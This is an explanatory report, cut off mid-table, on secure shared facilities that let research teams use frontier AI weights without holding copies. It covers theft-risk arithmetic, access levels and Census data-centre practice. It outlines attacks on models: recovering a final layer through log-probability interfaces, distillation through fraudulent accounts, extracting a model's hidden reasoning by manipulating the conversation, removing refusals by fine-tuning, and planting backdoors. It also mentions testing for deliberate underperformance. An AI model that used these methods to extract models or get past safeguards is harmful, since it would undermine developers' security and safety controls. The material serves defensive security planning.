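# Secure shared facilities for frontier AI research: letting many teams use model weights that none of them holds

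## Using a model without holding a copy

A secure shared facility is a guarded computing site, or one operator's guarded systems, where many organisations run experiments on the same AI model without taking a copy away. A research team sends a question or a program over a network, the facility runs it, and the team receives the result. Statistical offices have long let researchers study confidential records on similar terms. In AI, such facilities matter mostly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. A handful of companies build these models at great expense, and many outsiders want to test them, study how they work internally or make them safer.

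Giving every team its own copy of the model would multiply the places from which someone could steal it. Researchers would mostly prefer having their own copies, though, because they could then do what they liked on their own machines.

### The file

A thief would take the model's weights. A language model is a very long calculation, and the weights are the numbers in it that training has set. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that define how a model behaves. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it.

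Weights are stored in ordinary computer files, whose rough size is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. One trillion parameters at one byte each make one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Mistral Large 4, a French model from October 2026, has one trillion parameters, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Some developers use fewer bytes per parameter. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, but Willison (2026) found that the download was only 1.56 terabytes. According to the model's information page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the weights use a four-bit format, or half a byte each. That accounts for 1.4 terabytes, and the rest is presumably the format's overhead plus some parts stored at higher precision.

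Outsiders have to guess the size of closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, based on how many obscure facts it could recall. Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's analysis without ambiguous questions and without a scoring step that Li had reported not using, and got about 1.5 trillion. They don't trust their own figure much either. At one byte per parameter, the two estimates give a range of 1.5 to 9.7 terabytes, which fits the "several terabytes" that Toner (2026) gives for leading models in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Toner, who heads a security and technology centre at Georgetown University, called the theft of such a file "non-trivial but possible". The thief would get the model's abilities without the expert team, the months of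 research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it, and could then build on it.

When someone steals model weights, the owner still has the original but can't know how many copies exist, and so can't be sure of recovering them all. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, have "no undo button", and the same is true of stolen ones. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further. At small cost, they can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

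On February 24, 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied and accepted a noncommercial licence. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a user of the forum 4chan posted a link to the whole package. Meta filed takedown requests, but people had already put the files on other sites, and one person had the 13-billion-parameter version running on a laptop. In a letter that Senator Josh Hawley's office released as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), two US senators asked whether the company had considered something much like a shared facility, in which researchers would get an online connection, or "a more limited sandbox provided by Meta", in place of the files.

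Today's largest models need data-centre hardware, which gives some protection against amateurs who steal a copy but very little against a company or a state. Seven providers were already selling access to Kimi K3 when Willison wrote about the release of its weights.

### Who keeps it

Suppose a research programme has twenty performers, meaning organisations or teams funded or permitted to do part of the work. There are three basic ways to arrange their access to a model.

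One option is to give every performer a copy of the weights. Twenty organisations besides the developer then hold them, and the model is about as secure as the most careless holder makes it. The advantage is that each performer can run any software at any time, without monitoring.

The developer can host the model and let outsiders connect to it, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs send requests and get answers. Only the developer holds the weights. Much outside research on closed models already works like this. *After the Award* (2026) examined ten publicly documented routes by which academic and nonprofit researchers get frontier models or computing for AI, and frontier developers ran six of them. But the developer has an interest in the results. It decides who may study its product and how closely, and it can withdraw an old version that someone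 needs to repeat an experiment.

A government or a neutral body can also host the model for everyone. The operator then holds the weights, and none of the twenty performers do. The drawback for a closed model is that it has one more holder than if the developer hosted it, because the developer normally keeps its own copy too. The advantage is that the host has less of a stake in the findings, and it may also be able to handle secret work or host several companies' models side by side.

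### How deep the access goes

A researcher may see and change every number inside a model that stays on someone else's computers, so how much of a model an outsider can reach is a separate question from who holds the weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) usefully sorts outside access into three depths. The classification uses three technical terms. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes an input. Log-probabilities express the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Gradients show how a small change to each number inside the model would change the result.

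| Depth | What an outsider can do | A task it permits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Ask a version without refusal training for help with a cyberattack, and grade the help |
| Grey-box | See or change some internals: read log-probabilities or activations, fine-tune on one's own data | Fine-tune the model on examples of a dangerous skill, to draw out ability that it does not show when asked |
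| White-box | See and change all activations, use gradients, fine-tune towards any goal | Alter activations in mid-computation, to test whether a model is doing badly on purpose |

Fine-tuning counts as grey-box access when researchers can only supply custom data, and as white-box access when they can also rewrite the loss function, the formula used to score the model during training.

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, each combining a depth of model access with information and time. Access Level 1 combines black-box access with minimal facts about the model, such as which topics its developer left out of the training data. Level 2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, including how the developer ran its own tests. Level 3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information, including full internal reports. Levels 1 and 2 allow at least 20 business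 days, the period that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Level 3 allows more than 20. Reading activations counts as grey-box access in the general scheme, but Level 2 leaves it out, so a team that only wanted to read activations would have to request Level 3.

In practice, access was much more limited. Outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model, and the evidence for its value came from models whose weights anyone could download. Charnock and colleagues thought Level 2 was "clearly within reach" for the companies. They also noted that parameters can stay on the developer's servers even when evaluators have deep access, which is the technical premise of a shared facility.

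Deeper access carries its own risk. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's internal dimensions, and the same paper warns that activations and gradients might let a visitor reconstruct a layer, or conceivably all the weights, without copying the file. Reconstructing a whole trillion-parameter model would be much harder than reconstructing one layer. Still, keeping the weights inside the facility protects them less when outsiders can measure everything the weights do.

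A facility that gave everyone the same modest level of access would probably shut some people out. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, which combined a survey of published research with interviews of AI researchers, found that access to relevant models often limits research, and that the kind of access people need varies greatly between research areas.

### One experiment, start to finish

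A university team might want to know whether a model carries an internal sign that a statement is false. The team has 2,000 sentences, half of them true, each about 20 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). It wants to record the activations for every token and train a small detector on them. Closed developers don't publish their models' dimensions, so this example uses those of Kimi K3, which has 93 layers and 7,168 activations per token at each layer.

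Before a team can run anything, someone has to verify its members' identities, get a contract signed and open accounts. A project can fail at this stage with little notice. *After the Award* describes an "authorization gap" in which an institution wins a seat that it cannot clear for the intended group, or an account that it cannot use with the relevant data, and the award still counts as access. The study examined published terms, not waiting times, so the time lost this way is unknown. The main leak risk at this stage is that someone gets in with a false identity or another person's password.

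Next the team submits its job. A plain prompt poses little risk to the weights, but a program runs beside them and might read them. The operator can offer a fixed menu of commands, inspect each program, or allow only authorised software to run where the weights are, as the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) proposes. Inspection takes time and shows whoever reads the code what the team is trying to do.

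The job runs when processors become free. If it contains a mistake, the team finds out afterwards and has to start again, whereas on its own machine it would have corrected the line and carried on. Charnock and colleagues mention that some privacy-preserving set-ups also need all parties to be online at the same time. The dangers during the run are a program that escapes its restrictions and the operator's own staff, some of whom can log in to everything.

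The result is the hardest part to police. At one byte per number, the activations for a single token take up about 0.67 megabytes, so this team's ordinary, legitimate experiment on 40,000 tokens produces about 27 gigabytes. At the same rate, activations for 2.3 million tokens, roughly the text of twenty novels, would take up as much space as Kimi K3's entire weights file. Volume alone therefore doesn't distinguish research from theft, and no reviewer can tell by eye whether a few gigabytes of decimals are activations or part of the weights. A cap on how fast data may leave slows this team as well as a thief.

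The team can avoid this problem by doing more of the work inside the facility. If it trains its detector there and takes out only the finished detector for the best layer, along with its error rate, the output shrinks to 7,168 numbers, under 30 kilobytes, which a reviewer can handle. But the team can then no longer browse the raw data. If the detector fails on sentences about geography, for example, the team has to write another job and rejoin the queue to investigate. This hampers exploratory work much more than work with a settled plan.

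All of this also takes up the host's staff time. Charnock and colleagues name staff time and security as the two main obstacles to wider access, and they suggest standard procedures and a single liaison for each evaluation.

### What a locked room cannot hold

There are three separate assets worth stealing: the weights, the abilities a model displays in its outputs, and the research ideas in people's heads. Guarding the weights does not by itself protect the other two.

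A facility protects the weights best, because it can keep them in one place and watch the exits. (How much theft risk this removes takes some calculation, and depends heavily on who is trying.)

Abilities are harder to protect than weights, because using a model means receiving its outputs. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers so that it acquires similar skills. On September 8, 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. MeriTalk reported that the agencies put the total at billions of tokens over millions of interactions. A billion tokens of text is a few gigabytes, so a limit on outgoing data that would delay a terabyte of weights for months might let a billion tokens out in hours. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, one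 of the six, Moonshot AI, allegedly drew millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models for its Kimi family. If that is true, anyone can now download a model with some of the abilities of Claude and GPT, although the weights of those closed models did not leak. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's development in AI, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

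Toner points out that distillation lets a competitor speed up or skip some phases of development, but not steal a model wholesale. A facility with a few hundred known users can also watch for it more easily than a company selling to the public. But the defences can hurt research. The three agencies advised companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, and to inform legitimate researchers. This is important because a scientist flagged by mistake would otherwise publish measurements of a model whose answers had been altered.

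A facility protects ideas less than any other asset. The secrets of training a model often amount to a few sentences, Toner says, and researchers commonly carry them between companies when they change jobs. In 2023 an intruder took information of this kind from OpenAI's internal message channels. No rule about where weights are stored would have prevented that. A shared facility may even slightly increase the risk of leaks, since its reviewers read the code of competing teams, and evaluators who work for several developers can unintentionally pass know-how between them.

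A facility should therefore be judged both by how much leakage its design removes, compared with giving every performer a copy, and by how much research it slows down or prevents. A facility that offered only black-box prompts and short, vetted answers could do very well at limiting leakage, but the team with the 2,000 sentences could not have used it.

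## How much theft risk one shared facility removes

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) advised AI companies to keep every copy of a model's weights on a small number of monitored systems and to let fewer people access them. Both recommendations were on a short list of urgent priorities, and RAND thought companies could do most of it within about a year. The advice was about a company's own servers and staff, but it matters more for a research programme with twenty performers, because the copies would then be in twenty organisations with different budgets and habits.

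RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. One is to find an extra copy with weaker protection, so a company can guard its main servers well and still have its model stolen because somebody left the file on another machine.

The report also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attackers that a system at each level would probably stop.

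| Level | Attackers it should mostly stop | How it treats the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Keeps them inside the organisation, encrypted where possible |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Stores them only on servers and tracks the copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Puts them on dedicated devices, behind software that makes copying hard |
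| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolates the storage and limits output in hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Cuts the storage network off from the outside world |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it, and the cost rises steeply. An attacker has to get through two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that some of the missing measures might take five years to develop.

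The experts disagreed about how few people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless only a few tens of people have access, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. To ease the conflict, RAND suggested an interface through which people can use the weights but not copy them, which is what a shared facility offers its visitors.

The risk of theft rises with the number of people who can copy the file. If each of them had one chance in a thousand of stealing it in a given year (an invented figure), and twenty performers had five such people each, the chance that at least one would steal it that year would be about 9.5%. With fifteen such people, all at one facility, it would be 1.5%.

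### Twenty copies against one

The same kind of arithmetic works for whole organisations. Let N be the number of performers, and p the chance that someone steals the weights from any one of them within a year. If the thefts are independent of each other, the chance that every copy stays safe is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one theft is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

One theft is the right thing to count, because a thief needs only one copy and nobody can reliably take it back.

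With a shared facility, a thief has two routes. One is to break into the facility itself, and h is the yearly chance that somebody manages this. The other starts from a performer's remote account: an attacker steals a password, say, logs in as a researcher and finds a way from there to the weights. Let r be the chance of this happening through any one performer's account. The chance of at least one theft is now:

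1 − (1 − h)(1 − r)^N

Nobody knows the real values of p, h and r, so all the numbers below are illustrative. Counting known thefts would give figures that are too low. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of major state operations they knew about had never become public.

With twenty performers, p at 2%, h at 3% and r at 0.1%, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 33% if everyone gets a copy and 4.9% if they share the facility. Over five years at the same rates, the chances rise to 87% and 22%, though few thieves would want a five-year-old model.

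In this example the facility is actually easier to rob than any single performer, and it still comes out far ahead because there is only one of it. The value of h at which the two arrangements are equally risky is:

1 − ((1 − p)/(1 − r))^N

For twenty performers that comes to about 32%, so theft from the facility could be sixteen times as likely as theft from a single performer before the facility lost its advantage. The margin shrinks quickly with fewer performers.

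| Performers | At least one theft, everyone has a copy | At least one theft, shared facility | Break-even h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 3.5% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 33% | 4.9% | 32% |
| 50 | 64% | 7.7% | 62% |

With two performers, the facility is only slightly safer than handing out copies, and a small error in the guess for h would make copies the safer choice. A programme with two or three careful performers might do just as well by giving them copies and spending the money on their security.

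The result is also sensitive to r, because each performer has an account. If r were 1% instead of 0.1%, the twenty-performer facility would have a 21% chance of theft instead of 4.9%. At an r of about 1.85%, it would have no advantage. So a remote account has to be much less dangerous than a copy, and most of the design work in a shared facility goes into reducing the danger from each account.

### Thefts that happen together

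The assumption of independence overstates the facility's advantage. Performers run much the same software, so a flaw in it exposes all of them. According to RAND, well-funded attackers look for flaws in widely used programs because they can use one discovery in many operations at little extra cost. The WannaCry attack exploited such a flaw and infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries.

If thefts tend to happen together, they are concentrated in fewer years, so the chance of at least one in a given year is lower for the same p. Suppose half of each performer's 2% risk comes from a shared flaw that would expose all twenty at once. The chance of at least one theft then falls from 33% to 19%, and the break-even h falls from 32% to about 18%. If a theft from one performer always meant a theft from all twenty, twenty copies would be no riskier than one, and the facility in the example would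 be the worse choice.

That last case is unrealistic, since a dishonest employee or a badly configured server is usually a local problem. Shared flaws also raise p, because an attacker with a working method can try it on the twentieth university with little extra effort. Correlation probably only narrows the facility's advantage in a large programme, but it could easily eliminate that advantage in a programme of two or three performers.

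Some performers are also more likely than others to lose their copy. If nineteen of them have a 1% chance and one careless performer has a 21% chance, the average is still 2%, and the chance of at least one theft is 35%. Refusing the careless performer a copy would cut that to 17%, about half, without building anything, but it's hard to know in advance which performer to refuse. Meta chose which applicants could have LLaMA, and the files were on a public forum about a week later.

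### One rich target

One objection to a shared facility is that it would attract attackers who would never have targeted a university laboratory. To account for this, suppose that each performer with a copy would face one serious attempt a year, with a 2% chance of success, and that all twenty attempts now go to the facility instead. If the facility is no better defended than a performer, h rises to 33%, just past the break-even point, and using a single site would not reduce the risk of theft. To keep h at 3%, the facility has to hold each attempt to a success rate of about 0.15%, which makes it roughly thirteen times as hard to break into as a performer.

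The usual reply, that one site can afford defences that twenty cannot, seems mostly right. Guards, special hardware and a round-the-clock security team cost about the same whether they protect a model for one user or for twenty. Some of the necessary staff are also scarce. At SL4, RAND expects a security team to have experience with intelligence agencies and to be able to find unknown software flaws itself. A country might be able to staff one or a few such teams for AI research, but presumably not one for every university department.

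The objection also assumes that attackers would spread evenly across twenty performers, which understates the risk of giving each performer a copy. Attackers could all target the weakest one. If one performer faced twenty attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success that year would be 64%.

Organisations that invested heavily in security have still suffered severe breaches. RAND's examples include several US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. Its experts were deeply divided about defending against the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

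If the pessimists are even roughly right, p and h are both large for that kind of attacker. If both are 50%, the chance that none of twenty copies is stolen during the year is about one in a million, while the facility has a 51% chance of theft. The facility is still the better choice, but nobody should use it for a model whose theft would be intolerable.

A facility that researchers use from their own offices needs some connection to the outside, so it gives up part of the protection that isolation would provide. RAND thought in 2024 that no one could protect a model from the most capable attackers if the model interacted with the internet, and it recommended completely isolated networks for research on the weights.

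### The developer's copy

The calculation so far leaves out the copy that the developer normally keeps whatever the programme does. Let d be the yearly chance that someone steals that copy. Including this risk multiplies every result by (1 − d), which changes the totals but not the break-even value of h.

With d at 3%, handing out twenty copies gives a 35% chance of at least one theft anywhere, compared with 7.8% for a government facility. If the developer hosts the research itself, the chance is 4.9%, because there is only one site to steal from. On these numbers, an independent host adds about three percentage points of risk. That may be worth accepting for research that the developer cannot steer or cut off, but it should be counted as a disadvantage.

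The developer's own security also limits how much any facility can reduce theft risk. If d is 20%, even the best-defended government site can't bring the total risk below 20%. In that case, it would make sense to spend money on securing the developer's servers first.

Keeping several companies' models at one site changes the chance of losing them all together more than it changes the average number stolen. If four developers each have a 3% chance of losing a model from a separate research site in a given year, and thefts are independent, the chance of losing all four that year is less than one in a million. In a single facility with an h of 3%, a complete break-in takes all four models, so the chance is 3%. The expected number of stolen models is the same in both cases. A government that fears one rival acquiring every leading model at once should care about the difference, and could insist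 on separate systems for each model within the site.

### Everyone stops at once

Concentration also changes the effect of outages. Suppose each site is down for seven days a year. Twenty teams lose 140 team-days in total whether they hold their own copies or share a facility. With separate copies, though, the outages come at different times, so a team with an urgent deadline can borrow another team's machine, whereas an outage at the shared facility stops the whole programme.

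Strong security can also make failures last longer. At SL5, RAND puts security well ahead of availability. Its example is a ban on connecting outside devices to the isolated network, even to debug a critical fault. A second site would keep the research going, but it would need a second copy of the weights. In the twenty-performer example, a backup with the same 3% chance of a break-in raises the total risk from 4.9% to 7.8%.

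Sabotage could be worse than an outage because it may go unnoticed. Someone who secretly alters the facility's model alters the results of every team that uses it. With twenty separate copies, two laboratories might run the same test, get different answers and investigate. A shared facility loses that safeguard and has to replace it. Operators can compare the stored weights with a known fingerprint before each run, similar to the frequent checks of systems against a trusted baseline in RAND's SL3. They can also have an outside team keep the fingerprint, so that an insider would have to tamper with both the weights and the fingerprint.

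### What a remote account can still do

The calculation combines all the dangers of remote use into one number, r. A taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, tried to separate them. With support from Google, it consulted 39 experts, partly through three workshops in late 2025. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts the dangers of outside access into seven risks and one possible outcome, "weaponisation", which means using a model to do real harm. It then rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk.

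| Risk | Outputs | Readable internals | Writable internals | Infrastructure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model theft: taking the weights, or imitating the model by distillation | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction: learning enough about the training to build a similar model | Low | Medium | Not rated | Low |
| Model manipulation: altering the model lastingly, for instance with a hidden backdoor | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |
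| Jailbreak or safety bypass: getting past its safeguards | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Accidental exposure: leaking something by mistake | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Credential compromise: using someone else's login | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Access persistence: keeping access after the project has ended | Medium | Not rated | High | High |
| Outcome: weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |

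"High" means that the attack would be significantly harder without that type of access, "medium" that the access helps noticeably, and "low" that it contributes little or indirectly. The ratings are the experts' judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They can't supply a value for r because they describe how useful a type of access is to an attacker, not how often attacks succeed. They can help in deciding which accounts need the most protection.

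Readable internals have the highest theft rating because the category includes reading the weights. A shared facility can remove the simplest way to steal them by letting a team read activations without giving it direct access to the weights. Outputs have a medium rating mostly because of distillation, which a facility can do less to prevent.

Write access to a model's internals is the most dangerous type of access overall, according to Hurel and colleagues, because an attacker can tamper with the model's behaviour directly. A fairly simple precaution is for each team that wants to fine-tune to work on a temporary version inside the facility, which the operator can delete when the project ends. A backdoor planted by one team would then not reach the others, provided that nobody reuses the altered version.

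The taskforce found that access to infrastructure, meaning the servers and networks the model runs on, is the hardest kind to detect and revoke. Few research projects need this access, and a facility could reasonably limit it to its own staff.

Stolen logins are a risk whatever other protections a facility has. In August 2025 Google reported that attackers had stolen digital access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer databases at Salesforce. The attackers used the chatbot's permissions to take large volumes of customer data without breaking into Salesforce itself. A facility with twenty performers is similarly exposed through whichever performer has the weakest office network. Hurel and colleagues recommend physical security keys, logins that expire automatically, and a check of each evaluator's own security before access begins. All three would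 lower r but add to the paperwork before an experiment can start.

Capability reconstruction depends more on knowledge than on files, so preventing it calls for a different approach. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a follow-up to RAND's work on weights, mainly recommends dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At a shared facility, this would mean keeping teams' projects separate from each other, and perhaps from most of the operator's staff. The theft calculation does not include leaks of knowledge.

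### Recovering a layer through the interface

An account holder can sometimes work out part of a model without access to its weights file. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed they could recover part of a commercial language model through its ordinary paid interface. Hurel and colleagues cite this work as evidence of the risk.

The method depends on the last step of the model's calculation, which multiplies the final list of activations by a fixed grid of weights to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The higher the score, the more likely the token is to come next. In a model as wide as Kimi K3, which has 7,168 activations per layer, every possible list of scores is a mixture of the same 7,168 basic patterns, even if the vocabulary has 160,000 tokens. Someone who collects a few more than 7,168 complete lists will find that the extra ones are just mixtures of the others,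 which reveals the model's width. Standard linear algebra then recovers the grid itself, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

Commercial interfaces didn't return complete lists of token scores, but some let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens and see the log-probabilities of the likeliest few. A user could piece together the full list by raising the scores of one group of tokens after another until their log-probabilities were shown. Providers restricted this combination of features after the researchers warned them, making the attack harder and more expensive.

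The loss would be limited to the final layer, which, with a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, would hold about 1.1 billion numbers, or 0.04% of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters. The method doesn't extend to earlier layers because their calculations involve more than a single multiplication. But a research facility that gives its users every log-probability restores access that public interfaces removed, and activations from inside the model reveal even more. With vetted users, risking the final layer seems acceptable because it is of little use without the rest, but allowing unlimited measurements at every layer would be harder to justify.

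### Distillation on a large scale

Distillation requires a great many answers from the model, but no mathematics of this kind. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which many legitimate customers would exceed.

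The reported numbers then grew. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a single campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba ran to 151 million exchanges, more than nine times the February total for three companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, covers cases between December 2025 and August 2026. The only one involving the company's strongest class of models was a distillation case. In their September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that the companies avoided detection by sending requests through several providers and a grey market of intermediaries, and by switching routes automatically when one was blocked.

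These tactics would work poorly against a shared facility, where the operator knows every user. Split among twenty teams, 151 million exchanges would be about 7.5 million each, which the operator should notice. A smaller and better-chosen set of answers might still go unnoticed, especially if a legitimate team collected it for research and a thief then stole it.

Some outputs are also worth far more than others. On September 30, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation, active since early July, to extract the model's "protected reasoning", the text a reasoning model writes while it works through a task. OpenAI withholds most of this text from users. The operators manipulated the conversation to get the model to repeat what it had written privately, without breaking the company's encryption or entering its databases. OpenAI linked part of the activity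 to people associated with Moonshot AI, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises OpenAI's November report on its defences. In the company's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. If a user edits an earlier message, the interface now discards the private reasoning that followed it. Another filter checks whether the instructions that the model sends to outside tools contain reasoning. OpenAI also found that smaller models trained on exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security tasks than models trained on summaries of it, which helps explain why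 people try to extract it.

O'Shei objects that customers need to see this reasoning, because it is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Safety researchers who study whether a model's stated reasoning matches its behaviour also need the raw text, which is what a distiller most wants. A shared facility could let these researchers read and analyse the reasoning on the facility's machines, and release only the measurements.

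## Secure data centres for census and health records

Statistical offices have handled confidential records in roughly this way for four decades. In 1982 the US Census Bureau set up a centre where economists could use microdata, the records of individual people, households and firms, but they had to travel to the bureau's headquarters near Washington. From 1994 it opened secure rooms around the country with universities and other partners. There are now 37 of these Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs), according to the bureau's page of the same name, revised in February 2026. The bureau has counted more than 600 current and completed projects, though that figure is probably several years old.

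When a centre opened in Pittsburgh in April 2026, the Miami Herald described it as a windowless basement room with ten computers. The records stay on servers in Bowie, Maryland, and each centre is a guarded place for viewing them.

### From proposal to desk

A researcher discusses the idea with the local centre's administrator before writing a full proposal, usually over several drafts. The proposal must list the datasets, write out the equations and describe the results the team hopes to publish. It must also show that the project will benefit the Census Bureau, because the law lets outsiders see the records only as temporary staff who assist with the Bureau's work. The *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026), published by the Bureau, list 13 acceptable kinds of benefit, such as finding errors in a survey or producing new population estimates. Projects that use tax data need two benefits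 and a review by the Internal Revenue Service. If an AI company set a similar condition, outside researchers hoping to show that its model was unsafe might struggle to meet it.

Researchers apply to the federal statistical agencies through a common portal, managed by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). They submitted 317 applications in 2025, according to the NCSES *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026). Agencies took an average of 53 days to review a request for one agency's data, against a limit of 84 days, and 129 days when several agencies had to agree, against a limit of 168 days. Requests that also need approval from outside the system, for example from a state government, have averaged 196 days since the portal opened in December 2022.

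Vetting comes next. Every researcher who will see the records, including US citizens, must have lived in the country for three of the past five years, pass a background check and swear an oath. The University of Utah's *Future RDC Researcher FAQ* gives the usual wait as three to four months, and applicants can't start vetting until the Census Bureau has approved their project. Adding the 53-day average, which is only a rough guide because it covers all the agencies, makes five or six months between submitting a proposal and starting work. Drafting takes extra time, and the University of Southern California's undated page *Proposal Process* says the proposal process alone often takes from six months to over a year.

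A host that runs short of staff may suspend or cancel access, which the averages do not reflect. Four agencies paused or postponed applications in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics went further in July and closed all but six of its restricted datasets. Those six attract about 80% of its applications. The agency cancelled pending and ongoing projects on the others, with one exception, whereas a team with its own copy of the data could have continued working. The American Statistical Association's *2026 Midyear Update* (2026) found that several statistical agencies had resumed hiring but still had substantially fewer staff than before 2025.

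### At the screen

Researchers work on thin clients, computers without hard drives that display the server's output and send back keystrokes and mouse movements. The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Researcher Experience and Resources* explains that these computers have no internet connection, so researchers can't download anything, and that the Bureau logs all their activity. Standard statistical software is available, but Bureau staff have to load any outside data a team needs or any program it wrote at home.

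The rules also cover what researchers say outside the room. Under the Census Bureau's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026), two members of the same project may not discuss an unreleased result over lunch, even to say whether an effect was positive. Handwritten notes must stay in the room. Researchers have a lifelong duty of confidentiality, and those who disclose confidential information face the same penalties as Bureau employees: a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both.

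Some researchers can now log in from home. The Census Bureau's *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research* requires newcomers to begin their first project at a centre, then work in a single approved space at home and let an administrator inspect it by video at least once a year. Every dataset in the project must be eligible for remote access. Six partner agencies, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the National Center for Health Statistics, don't allow it.

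### Checking what leaves

Two averages that are each safe to publish alone can reveal one person's data when combined. Suppose a researcher publishes an average income of $50,000 for 40 people, and later an average of $49,000 for the same group without one member. The totals are $2,000,000 and $1,911,000, so the missing person earned $89,000. To catch such cases, the Bureau requires sample counts for every group that a set of results defines, including groups the researcher didn't mean to describe.

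Business data need another test because one firm often dominates an industry. If three firms have sales of $100 million, $60 million and $5 million, the published total is $165 million. The second firm can subtract its own sales and conclude that the largest sold at most $105 million, which is only 5% above the true figure. Under the "p-percent rule", the Bureau withholds a total if the second-largest firm could estimate the largest firm's figure to within p percent. The Bureau keeps some of its thresholds secret.

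To release results, a researcher submits them with the programs that produced them, a memo and the supporting counts. The centre's administrator checks the package and passes it to a disclosure avoidance officer at the Bureau, who approves most requests. Difficult ones go to the Disclosure Review Board. FSRDC's *Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024) advised researchers to allow at least eight weeks for review, and the 2026 handbook cut this to six. Both figures are planning advice, not measured averages. Requests to release program code usually take at least a week. In 2024, so did requests to release only the direction of an effect and whether it was statistically significant.

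The Bureau also limits each project's total output. A project needs extra review if it releases more than 5,000 estimates from one sample, or more than one estimate for every 30 people or firms in it. A sample of 3,000 people therefore allows 100 estimates before extra review. The 5,000 cap becomes the tighter limit once a sample exceeds 150,000. Researchers can't avoid the limits by splitting their requests, because the Bureau counts estimates across the whole project.

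Counting helps guard against reconstruction attacks, in which someone treats each published figure as an equation about the hidden records and solves the equations together. Each new figure rules out some possible sets of records, and eventually only one may be left. The Bureau therefore discourages teams from taking out intermediate results that they don't plan to publish. Teams can still study these results inside, but they can't email a puzzling table to a colleague who has no access.

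### What a nearby centre did for economists

The Bureau opened its centres one at a time, which created a natural experiment. Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023), in *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, followed 10,060 empirical economists at US institutions from 1990 to 2019. They compared economists whose institution gained a centre with economists elsewhere who had none on site. Their model is, in words:

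yearly output = the economist's usual level + the trend at universities of similar rank + β if a centre has opened + chance variation

The number β is the estimated effect of having a centre at one's own institution.

| Output per economist per year | Average | Estimated effect of a centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
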